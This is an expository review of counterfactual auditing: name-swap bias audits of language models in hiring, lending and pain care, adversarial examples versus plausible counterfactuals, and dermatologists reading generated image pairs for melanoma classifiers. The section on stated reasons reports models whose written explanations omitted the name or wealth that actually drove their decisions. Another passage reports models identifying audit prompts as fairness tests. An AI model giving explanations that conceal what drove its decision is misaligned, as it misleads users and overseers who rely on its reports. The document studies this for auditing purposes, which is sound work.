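Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, automated the writing of counterfactual edits. It is the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on existing collections of counterfactuals. The user supplies a sentence and can choose a type of edit, such as negation or deletion, or put a blank where the change should go. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, Polyjuice writes edits without using the audited model. The auditor has to generate many edits and keep those that change the model's prediction most.

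MiCE, another editor from the same year, ties the search more closely to the prediction. According to *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), it masks part of the text and uses a fine-tuned language model to fill the gaps with text that fits the opposite label. It uses binary search to choose how much to mask, and keeps track of the replacements that changed the result with the highest confidence.

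These editors did not always produce text that a person would write. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) tested Polyjuice and found that some generated sentences still contained the words "BLANK" or "EMPTY".

### One model rewrites and another answers

Auditors now usually give the rewriting to a general-purpose language model. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used GPT-4o as the editor, and their procedure is typical:

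1. The editor lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages and genders of two job candidates.
2. It proposes other plausible values for each concept.
3. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else kept.
4. The audited model answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times.
5. The researchers compare the answers.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also automated the choice of what to test. Their editor reads 30 sample documents and proposes concepts that might matter. For each concept, it writes two versions of every test document, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens it. This procedure can find factors that no auditor had thought of, but only if the editor proposes them. For example, it found that two of the seven audited models approved formally written loan applications more often than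 informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

Both methods need only the audited model's answers. That is less access than the attribute search for images requires.

### A job application with two names

Changing a name doesn't require an editor. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built pairs of applicant profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender. One profile had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

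Only pairs with two different answers affect the result. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a "yes", c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n the number of all pairs. For GPT-3.5, these were 953, 443 and 24,024:

gap = (b − c)/n = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the name made no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they are from that:

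χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a credible explanation for this result. The researchers made four pairs for each job posting, so they also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The gap is a net figure. The two names got different answers in 5.8% of pairs, but many of these differences cancelled out. A model could have a gap of zero and still treat many applicants differently because of their names.

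#### Why one answer per version is not enough

Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model invites an applicant 60% of the time under either name. If an auditor asks once per name, the two answers will differ in 48% of attempts (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the name had an effect. Even with 50 answers per name, the difference between the two invitation rates has a margin of error of about 19 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 answers per name.

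A large effect can be detected with fewer trials. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the younger candidate in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and left the rest unchanged, it chose the younger candidate in only 30, a drop of 44 points with a margin of error of roughly 12.

For smaller effects, it is often better to spread the questions over many applications, as Gao and colleagues did. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as fixed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caution that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. It is safer to resubmit some unchanged documents and measure how often the answer changes. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex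 Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical study in which the answer changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated pairs, depending on the model.

Audits with more than two groups have to match this baseline to the number of groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentFairBench* that the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is normally wider than the gap between two, because six scores give more chances of an extreme value. With six groups and no real disparity, the first gap is about 2.25 times the second. In an earlier draft of the paper, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as a substantial disparity.

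### What recent audits found

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the name and pronoun on about 110 real IT résumés. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, the gaps between Black and White candidates in four open models were at most about 2 points. The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and three leading commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

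Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates, and they persisted after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

The edited résumés were equally plausible in the plain and the detailed prompts, but the rest of the prompt differed in how closely it resembled a real hiring process. An audit of text therefore has to make the whole prompt realistic, not just the edited words.

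Vohra and Ravikiran found much smaller effects when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, again changing only names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect.

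This is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, which had also produced little bias in the earlier study. The models were also newer, so it is unclear from the two studies whether the prompts or the models explain the difference. Gao and colleagues did find a change across model generations. Of their fourteen models, only GPT-3.5 from 2023 favoured White names. The later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points.

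Part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study shows that models can identify an implausible situation as a test. The models ranked four candidates whose applications were identical apart from their names. Each application looked ordinary, but no recruiter receives four identical ones. The models ranked the candidates equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, compared with 2% when the applications differed in quality.

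Young and Matthews audited 17 models on pain treatment, stating the patient's race and sex or implying them through a name. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and differences in rated pain were within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence against a difference in opioid treatment is weaker because their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Responses varied far more with the choice of model and settings than with the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

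#### Stated reasons and actual effects

Paired edits can also test the reasons a model gives for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronoun. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, and criticised its format both times.

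Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. They measure a concept's effect by how much the answers change when the editor changes the concept:

effect = average of D_KL(P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | original question))

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The average is over the concept's alternative values. The researchers then check how often the model's explanations present that concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between this frequency and the average divergence.

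In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model has to decide who is "generally incompetent". These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the question no longer mentioned the men's wealth, it was no clearer, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Its "undetermined" answers apparently depended on the mention of income.

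On 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. On 30 medical exam questions, scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

### What else a name carries

The main objection to these audits is that a name conveys more than race or gender. Morla and colleagues write that names also suggest social class and differ in familiarity, and that no name-based audit can fully separate these factors. When they tested models on the names they used, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred varied with race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) reports the typical education level of mothers of children with each name. In one of its lists, 11 of 18 names are in the highest quarter for maternal education, compared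 with none of 14 in another.

This objection affects the claim that the model responded to race, but not the claim that it treated applicants differently because of a name. If two applications that differ only in the name get different answers, the name made the difference, whatever the model associates with it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) adds that the pairs must represent groups of people whose treatment matters. Because race and class are related to what people can put on a résumé, the same résumé may be typical of one group and unusual in another.

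Auditors use several controls:

- **Many names.** *Bias in the Tails* (2026) draws on 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender, so that no single name decides the result. This doesn't help if most names in a group suggest the same social class.
- **A check on the signal.** *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) asked the audited models to classify the names, and all of them read the names as intended. Without such a check, a null result could mean that a model missed the signal.
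- **Irrelevant edits and planted effects.** Vohra and Ravikiran also compared groups that differed in nothing relevant, to see how often their method raised a false alarm. They then added artificial disparities to the triage rankings, and the method reliably recovered the larger ones.
- **A different signal.** Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college alumni group instead. They paired historically Black colleges with mostly White ones of similar standing in the same city, such as Howard and Georgetown in Washington, and still found gaps.

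Karvonen and Marks also have the most direct evidence that race itself played a part. Using separate examples, they found a pattern in the open models' internal activity that corresponded to race. When they neutralised it, the gaps in the college experiment shrank substantially. This control requires access to the model's internals, which most auditors of commercial systems don't have.

Edits written by a language model can change even more than swapping a name does. Arcuschin and colleagues had a second model judge whether each edit isolated its concept, and dropped 235 of 556 concepts (42%) as a result. An edit meant to change only the prestige of a school replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. Edits meant to shorten a résumé removed achievements. Some concepts, such as length, may be impossible to isolate, because a résumé can hardly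 get much shorter without losing content.

Removing a concept causes the opposite problem, because the remaining text can still imply it. Matton and colleagues deleted the statement that a patient was anorexic, but the question still described her refusing meals and calling herself fat. The small effect they measured may only mean that the model could still infer the diagnosis.

### Who checked the edited texts

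Human checks of the edited texts were limited, and the researchers mostly did them themselves. Matton and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-4o's edits for coherence, completeness and unintended changes. They found errors in 6% of the social bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. One edit deleted an ultrasound finding but left a reference to "this adnexal mass" in the question. Another removed the word "man" but left "he". A third was meant to swap two people's races but also swapped their genders.

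One of Arcuschin's co-authors rated 75 pairs of edited texts on a five-point scale, and 80% of the ratings were within one point of the automated judge's. But both were rating whether the edit had isolated its concept, not whether anybody would have written the text. A loan application from a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia could pass that test. Such an applicant is unusual but possible, so rejecting the text automatically would also be a mistake.

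Young and Matthews used six cases that a language model drafted and one of the two researchers edited, without review by a clinician. They also used 50 cases written by clinicians, and found no bias in either set. Having clinicians write the cases makes the medical content more credible, but it doesn't show that each case remained believable under all eight combinations of race and sex.

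## How plausible counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples

In their 2020 paper on plausible counterfactuals, subtitled *Auditing Deep Learning Classifiers with Realistic Adversarial Examples*, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser describe their search as a plausible attack on the audited model. They also favor small changes because people are less likely to notice them, which is an attacker's reason. But people can learn from an explanation only if they notice the change. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because the same calculation can produce both.

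### The same calculation

Wachter and colleagues themselves called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how similar the results are. One of their comparisons is between Wachter's method and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Suppose the model computes a linear score f(x) with weights w, and its decision changes at zero. The two methods then change the anchor by these amounts:

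DeepFool: δ = −f(x)/‖w‖² · w

Wachter's method, with squared straight-line distance: δ = −f(x)/(‖w‖² + λ) · w

Both changes point in the same direction, and they become identical as λ approaches zero. In the earlier example with the score 2a + b − 3, ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5, and DeepFool reaches the nearest point on the boundary by raising a by 0.6 and b by 0.3. The paper states that the methods coincide at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), but this seems to be a slip. In the example, that λ is 1.25, and Wachter's method would raise a by only 0.48 and b by 0.24, leaving the score at −0.3 instead of 0.

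Counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks remain similar when they use a generator. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare a counterfactual method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder with an attack that searches the latent space of a GAN. If both use the same generator and can change every feature, they solve the same problem. An attack can therefore produce a realistic result just as an explanation method can.

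Neural networks are not linear, so the researchers also compared the methods on real data about income and bail decisions. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then measured the correlation between the rankings. It was between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same kind, and fell as low as 0.63 when only one of the two used a generator. All the data were tabular, and the counterfactual methods could change every feature, including age and race, so the study is good evidence about the algorithms but weaker evidence about the explanations people would actually receive.

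Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation. The calculation alone can't answer this, because it includes the model's output and the distance from the original input but not what the altered input really shows.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a man, and a search then edits the face. There are four possible outcomes:

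| | The classifier still says "man" | The classifier now says "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| **People still see a man** | Correct: the edit was irrelevant and had no effect | Error: the classifier reacted to an irrelevant edit |
| **People now see a woman** | Error: the classifier missed a relevant edit | Correct: the classifier reacted to a relevant edit |

The face editor used in 2020 could produce either result in the right-hand column, one by changing the gender attribute and the other by changing only the hair colour. If the classifier's probabilities are the same in both cases, so is the search's measure of adversarial power. Del Ser and colleagues write that their framework looks for a man's face that the model could misclassify as female, but the search only checks whether the output changes.

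A model can also keep the same prediction when a change to the image alters the class people see. This error, in the bottom left of the table, gets less attention. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies it with handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 for human readers, but classifiers trained to resist small changes still classify it as a 3.

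They also tested a classifier that had a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not make the classifier's answer differ from the original label. The researchers then edited digits by hand within this limit so that people would read them as other digits. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images, and on 60% of images edited by an algorithm. The guarantee was valid, but it relied on the assumption that no change within the limit could turn one digit into another.

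A search for changed outputs cannot find this kind of error. To look for it, an auditor would have to use the editor to change the true class, then keep the images for which the model's output stays the same.

The table also leaves out some possibilities. With more than two classes, the true class and the prediction can both change but the prediction can still be wrong, for example if somebody edits a 4 into a 9 and the classifier reads a 7. The classifier may also have been wrong about the anchor. Delaney and colleagues describe a self-driving car that mistakes a round red postbox for a red light, but would not have if the postbox had been square. Here the true class stays the same and the changed output corrects an error. The comparison is still useful to an auditor because it suggests that the model relies too much on roundness.

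### Why the altered image needs a human label

Suppose a search edits 100 photographs of men and the classifier labels 90 of the results "woman", a flip rate of 90%. The auditor then asks people what they see. Among those 90 images, they see a woman in 60 and a man in 20, and they disagree about the other 10. Among the 10 images that the classifier still labels "man", they see a woman in 4. The classifier has made 24 clear errors, and a search that kept only images whose labels changed would have discarded 4 of them. The same flip rate could occur with no errors or with many more.

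Attackers usually make changes so small that the picture looks the same, and then assume that its class is the same too. An auditor who wants visible changes can't assume this, because a good generator can draw a convincing smile or a convincing woman, and the classifier's new answer may be correct. Plausible counterfactuals therefore need human labels more than adversarial noise does.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that, in general, a limit on the distance between two images cannot replace human labels as a check that the true class has stayed the same. The distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the original classification task.

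Their procedure is a reasonable model for an audit. They showed the altered digits to several people and counted the true class as changed only if more than 70% agreed on the same new label. Their definitions also include a "garbage class" for images that have no valid label. An audit needs this option so that labellers don't have to guess at pictures such as the broken digits in Del Ser and colleagues' experiment.

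For gender, the label can only record how people perceive the face, because a generated face doesn't belong to anyone who could be asked. Hiding the classifier's answer and the anchor from the labellers would also make sense, since either could influence their labels. They could then compare the two images in a separate step to judge whether the change is plausible.

### Two accounts of the difference

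Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are distinct because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. He imagines a classifier that correctly labels every input that has a true label. We could still find a counterfactual by working out how a 3 would have to change to be classified as a 9, but no attack could succeed because the classifier would never be wrong.

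This argument seems correct and fits the table. A perfect classifier produces only the two correct outcomes, and we can still find a counterfactual among them. Freiesleben's definition of adversarial examples covers the errors in the top right but not those in the bottom left, because it requires the prediction to change. Tramèr and colleagues use a broader definition that includes both.

Determining the true label is harder. Freiesleben relies on expert human judgement and accepts that some inputs have no true label. This works for smiles and digits, but less well for loans. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it may not be able to tell whether a changed decision was an error.

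Freiesleben names a second, less important difference. A counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different output, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Closeness matters in an explanation because a more distant input may contain changes that had no effect on the output but look like reasons for it. For example, a woman who was refused a loan might see an alternative applicant who earns more and is a man, and conclude that her gender counted against her even if it made no difference.

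Many plausible counterfactuals don't meet this condition, because the search gives up some closeness for realism or a stronger effect. One example is the edited photograph of an actor in which several features changed together. An auditor can undo the changes one at a time and check whether the output changes back.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, but still look for a difference between them. They reject two reasons Wachter and colleagues gave for separating them. The first was that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, but other researchers have fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel, a simple and visible change that still explains nothing. The second was that adversarial images don't belong to any possible world, but some still fool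 a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

They think the difference depends on whether the altered features mean anything to people. A person can understand "your income was too low", but not "this pixel was not red enough". They therefore expect that explaining an image classifier will require finding meaningful features inside the network. They imagine explaining that a picture would have been classified as a car if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

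The table shows why a meaningful change is not enough to distinguish a plausible counterfactual from an adversarial example. Blond hair is a meaningful feature, but if adding it changes the classifier's output from "man" to "woman" while people still see a man, the classifier has made the same kind of error as when changing a single pixel causes a misclassification. In a similar example from Freiesleben, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The number of pets is also a meaningful feature, but the change is still a deception.

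But Freiesleben's definition leaves out a difference that Browne and Swift rightly point out. The single pixel and the blond hair can both cause an error, but a non-expert can learn what to look out for only from the hair. An audit for non-experts therefore needs to check separately that the answer is wrong and that someone can say what changed. Image generators have since made the second check easier than Browne and Swift expected, because an auditor can now change hair or glasses without first finding a neuron for them.

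### Passing an attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, make use of the similarity. Their method, ACE, is one of the diffusion methods compared earlier, and it filters an adversarial attack as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the candidate image and let a diffusion model remove it. For the CelebA faces, this takes 5 of the model's 50 steps.
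2. Give the cleaned image to the audited model and compute how each pixel of the candidate would have to change to bring the output closer to the target class.
3. Change the candidate accordingly, with a penalty for moving away from the anchor, and repeat. The researchers use 50 rounds.
4. Mark the regions where the candidate differs most from the anchor. Redraw only these regions with the diffusion model, and copy the rest from the anchor.

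The first step, adding and removing noise, distinguishes this method from an ordinary attack. An ordinary attack builds up a fine pattern of pixel changes, but this step mostly destroys such patterns before they reach the audited model. Only changes that survive the filter can help the attack, and these tend to be larger shapes, such as a raised corner of the mouth. The method leaves the audited model unchanged. Training the model to resist attacks would also make attacks on it more meaningful, but this often lowers accuracy and would leave the auditor with a different model.

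On CelebA smiles, the candidate images changed the prediction in 99.82% of cases before the final step, but they contained visible artefacts and unnecessary changes to the hair. The final step raised the share of changed predictions slightly, to 99.86%, and lowered the split FID from 4.63 to 3.97 and the correlation difference from 3.05 to 1.73.

The method worked less well on ImageNet. With an L1 penalty on the size of the edit, it changed the prediction in 47% of cases for zebras and sorrel horses, 77% for cheetahs and cougars, and 85% for Egyptian and Persian cats. With an L2 penalty, which allows broader edits, the figures were 81%, 95% and 97%. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses many cues at once, including the animal's surroundings. An edit that stays close to the anchor may not change enough of them.

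The filter makes changes visible, but it doesn't keep the true class the same. If ACE gives a serious face a real smile, the classifier is right to label it "smiling", but it is wrong to do so if ACE only makes the cheeks redder. Both images count equally towards the 99.86%.

Jeanneret and colleagues then tested their findings by taking photographs, which few studies of counterfactuals do. Many of the counterfactuals that changed the prediction from "young" to "old" showed a frown. The researchers photographed a person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the prediction changed. This was an error, since frowning does not make a person older. Other counterfactuals suggested that the smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier did label a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more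 confident.

These photographs are better evidence than any generated image, because the classifier can't have been reacting to a trace left by a generator. A frown and make-up also literally meet the 2020 definition of plausibility. But the tests involved very few people, so they show that the errors can happen but don't show how common they are.

### Attacks that stay realistic

An attacker can also search among realistic images from the start. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) did this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* while trying to keep the true class fixed. They trained a separate generator for each class. The attack encodes an image with the generator for its class, then searches for the change to the latent code that most increases the classifier's error, moving each number in the code by at most 0.3. An altered six should still be a six, because its generator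 was trained only on sixes.

On handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, the attack made changes that a person could describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary attacks on the same classifiers made changes that looked like random noise. The researchers also created a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, for which they knew exactly which images were possible. For almost every ordinary attack, the possible image closest to the altered one was the original letter, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight out of the set of realistic images.

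Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on new images and the realistic attacks succeeded less often. The success of ordinary attacks hardly changed, unless the training included such attacks. The researchers conclude that realistic attacks find the kind of mistakes a classifier makes on new data, and that resistance to ordinary attacks is largely a separate property.

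A successful realistic attack is also a plausible counterfactual for which the classifier's answer is wrong. The two terms describe the same image, and only the purpose differs. Stutz and colleagues' method could help an auditor because it reduces the number of images whose true class changes, but it can't replace human labels. Most of the realistic attacks on one of their datasets, male and female faces from CelebA, did not look very realistic. A generator trained only on photographs of men may also produce a face that many people would take for a woman's.

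A normal accuracy test would often reveal these mistakes, but errors on rare combinations of attributes barely affect the average. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's standard training set. A classifier could get every blond man wrong and still classify about 99% of a similar set of photographs correctly. A targeted search can find such a weakness much faster than random sampling.

### Testing a biometric login

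Del Ser and colleagues contrast the two kinds of test using the example of a biometric login. Adversarial attacks, such as changing one pixel, test whether the login resists an attacker who wants the manipulation to go unnoticed. Plausible counterfactuals might show that new glasses or a beard stop the system from recognising its owner.

A face login can fail by locking out the owner or by letting in a stranger, and the choice of anchor affects which error the audit finds. If the auditor starts with an accepted photograph of the owner and looks for edits that change the output, the errors will be cases in which the owner is locked out. To find out who else could get in, the auditor can start with a rejected photograph of a stranger and look for edits that make the system accept it. The auditor can also edit the owner's face until people see somebody else, then check whether the system still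 accepts it. If it does, the error belongs in the bottom left of the table and is the more serious kind for a bank account.

At best, an adversarial test proves that no change within a fixed limit affects the model's answer. An unsuccessful attack is weaker evidence, because another attack might succeed. Even a proof covers only changes within the limit, and new glasses alter many pixels by far more than such limits usually allow. A face login could therefore pass the test and still reject its owner in new glasses. Raising the limit doesn't solve this, as the digit classifier with the guarantee also shows. If the limit is large enough to include a different person's face, the system has to accept that person too.

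An audit that uses only plausible counterfactuals misses adversarial weaknesses, because its generator produces realistic faces and will rarely produce the pixel patterns that attackers use. A face-recognition login could handle every haircut and pair of glasses in the audit and still accept a stranger who holds a specially printed pattern in front of the camera. The pattern doesn't meet the 2020 definition of plausibility because designing it takes a computer program, even though anybody could hold up the print.

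In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, better performance on realistic images barely changed the success rate of ordinary adversarial attacks, which supports treating the two tests as separate. A developer of a face-recognition login needs both tests because some people will try to break in, while most will be legitimate users with ordinary changes in appearance, such as new glasses.

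## How experts read counterfactual images in medical audits

Most people can tell when glasses have been added to a photograph of a person. Comparing two versions of a mole image, they might see that one mole is darker but not know what else to look for, or whether the difference should affect a diagnosis. Auditors of medical classifiers therefore ask clinicians to work out what changed.

The most detailed example comes from DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They audited five classifiers that tell melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it, such as moles. A journal published the final version later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Auditors could follow the same steps for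 other medical images:

1. Choose anchors similar to the images the classifier will receive in use.
2. Generate two counterfactuals from each anchor, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs with visible artefacts, and pairs in which the classifier does not give the intended answers.
4. Show the remaining pairs to clinicians in random order, without telling them which image is which.
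5. Ask the clinicians which image looks more malignant and how the two differ.
6. Count how often they name each feature, and in which of the two images it is stronger.
7. Compare these features with the ones doctors use.

The clinicians always compare two generated images, never a generated image with a real one. If the generator adds a slight blur to every image, the blur appears in both, so the clinicians won't mistake it for a reason behind the model's decision.

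### Five melanoma classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues took their classifiers from research and from app stores. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier from 2017, using the same training data. ModelDerm is an academic classifier from 2018, and a later version was approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition but combines three neural networks instead of 90. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the team's two dermatologists, calls such apps concerning because consumers don't know what they are getting.

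The anchors came from two collections. ISIC 2019 has dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying device that shows deeper layers of the skin, and Fitzpatrick17k has ordinary photographs. After removing images of unrelated skin conditions, the researchers had 20,260 dermoscopic images and 889 photographs. They used 282 photographs from a third collection, DDI, only to measure accuracy, and none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on them. DDI covers more skin tones, and none of the classifiers could have trained on it.

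The researchers trained ten GANs, one for each combination of a classifier and one of the two main collections. Each GAN took between a week and a month to train. Training required gradients from the classifiers, so the researchers extracted the apps' neural networks from the installation files. The method they adapted normally keeps counterfactuals very close to their anchors. They lowered the weight of that requirement from 100 to 3 so that they could see the changes.

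Two dermatologists, who each had six years of experience and had co-authored the study, then screened the images. An anchor remained in the study only if its pairs for all five classifiers passed. This left 92 photographs, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to have a similar number. Each dermatologist read 960 pairs, which is about 24 hours of work at half an hour per 20 pairs.

Because of the screening, the readers saw the same anchors for each classifier, which makes the classifiers easy to compare. But the results for ordinary photographs apply only to the one-tenth of those photographs on which all five generators worked well.

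#### From descriptions to numbers

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped similar descriptions, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", for example, both became a feature called prominence of skin grooves. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the resulting list or type something new. They also recorded whether a feature was present in only one image, stronger in one image, or just different.

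The score for a feature in a given direction is simple:

score = readings that note the feature in that direction / all readings for that classifier

Suppose two readers each look at 100 pairs, which gives 200 readings. If 120 readings note a darker lesion in the malignant image and 20 note it in the benign one, the feature's scores are 0.60 for malignant and 0.10 for benign. The researchers assigned a feature to one direction only if its score in that direction was more than twice its score in the other, as it is in this example.

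A score of 0.50 can mean that both readers noted the feature in half the pairs, or that one noted it in every pair and the other never did. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the feature affects the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues point out that readers may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect.

The researchers measured agreement on which image looked more malignant with Cohen's kappa:

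κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two images to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so agreeing on 80% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.6. These values measure each dermatologist's agreement with the classifier, not with the other dermatologist, so they don't show whether two doctors would name the same features.

The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers, except ModelDerm. Its kappa was negative on dermoscopic images, meaning less agreement than expected by chance, and agreement was also low on photographs. The dermatologists agreed most with Scanoma on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier can evidently respond to the features doctors expect and still diagnose less accurately than others.

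#### What the classifiers responded to

The table lists the features that the dermatologists noted most often in the dermoscopic pairs, starting with the most frequent.

| Classifier | In the lesion | Elsewhere in the image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Darker pigment, atypical pigment network, number of colours | Pink tint, small visible blood vessels, brown spots |
| ModelDerm | Darker pigment, redness, number of colours | Skin grooves, hair, pink tint |
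| Scanoma | Darker pigment, atypical pigment network, number of colours | Skin grooves, pink tint, net-like skin texture |
| SSCD | Darker pigment, atypical pigment network, patchiness | Blurriness, pink tint, brown spots |
| SIIM-ISIC | Darker pigment, blue-white veil, redness | Pink tint, redness, hair |

Darker pigment ranked first for every classifier, on both photographs and dermoscopic images. It usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. ModelDerm did not follow this pattern on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. Atypical pigment networks, several colours and a blue-white veil are also recognised warning signs.

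Features outside the lesion are harder to judge. Brown spots can indicate age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but they are not in the established diagnostic guidelines. Skin grooves and hair may show which part of the body the lesion is on. More prominent grooves shifted Scanoma's and ModelDerm's predictions towards "benign". Anyone sorting features into sound and unsound therefore needs a middle category for those that carry some medical information but that doctors don't normally use.

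Hair typically pushed the classifiers towards "benign" in dermoscopic images, but sometimes towards "malignant" in photographs. Daneshjou told Stanford HAI that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain some of the results for photographs, but most of the dermoscopic results went in the opposite direction.

The most worrying feature may be darker skin around the lesion, which was the second most common difference in the photographs and consistently pushed predictions towards melanoma. The effect was strongest for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The image pairs don't establish that the classifiers respond to skin tone, because shadows, camera settings or a slightly enlarged lesion could produce a similar change. DeGrave and colleagues find both explanations concerning because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately,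 and sensitivity to lighting could still disadvantage people with dark skin.

The researchers also looked at individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as melanoma because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the team's dermatologists would have ordered a biopsy too. Scanoma made the same mistake with another harmless lesion partly because it lacked prominent skin grooves, an absence that would not have misled any doctor.

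#### Checking the readings without a generator

The researchers had learned little from three standard saliency methods except that a classifier might be looking at the lesion. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, co-author Su-In Lee explains that saliency maps are unsuited to dermatology because the relevant features overlap and differ in texture and tone. Counterfactuals are therefore more useful here, but also harder to check against other methods.

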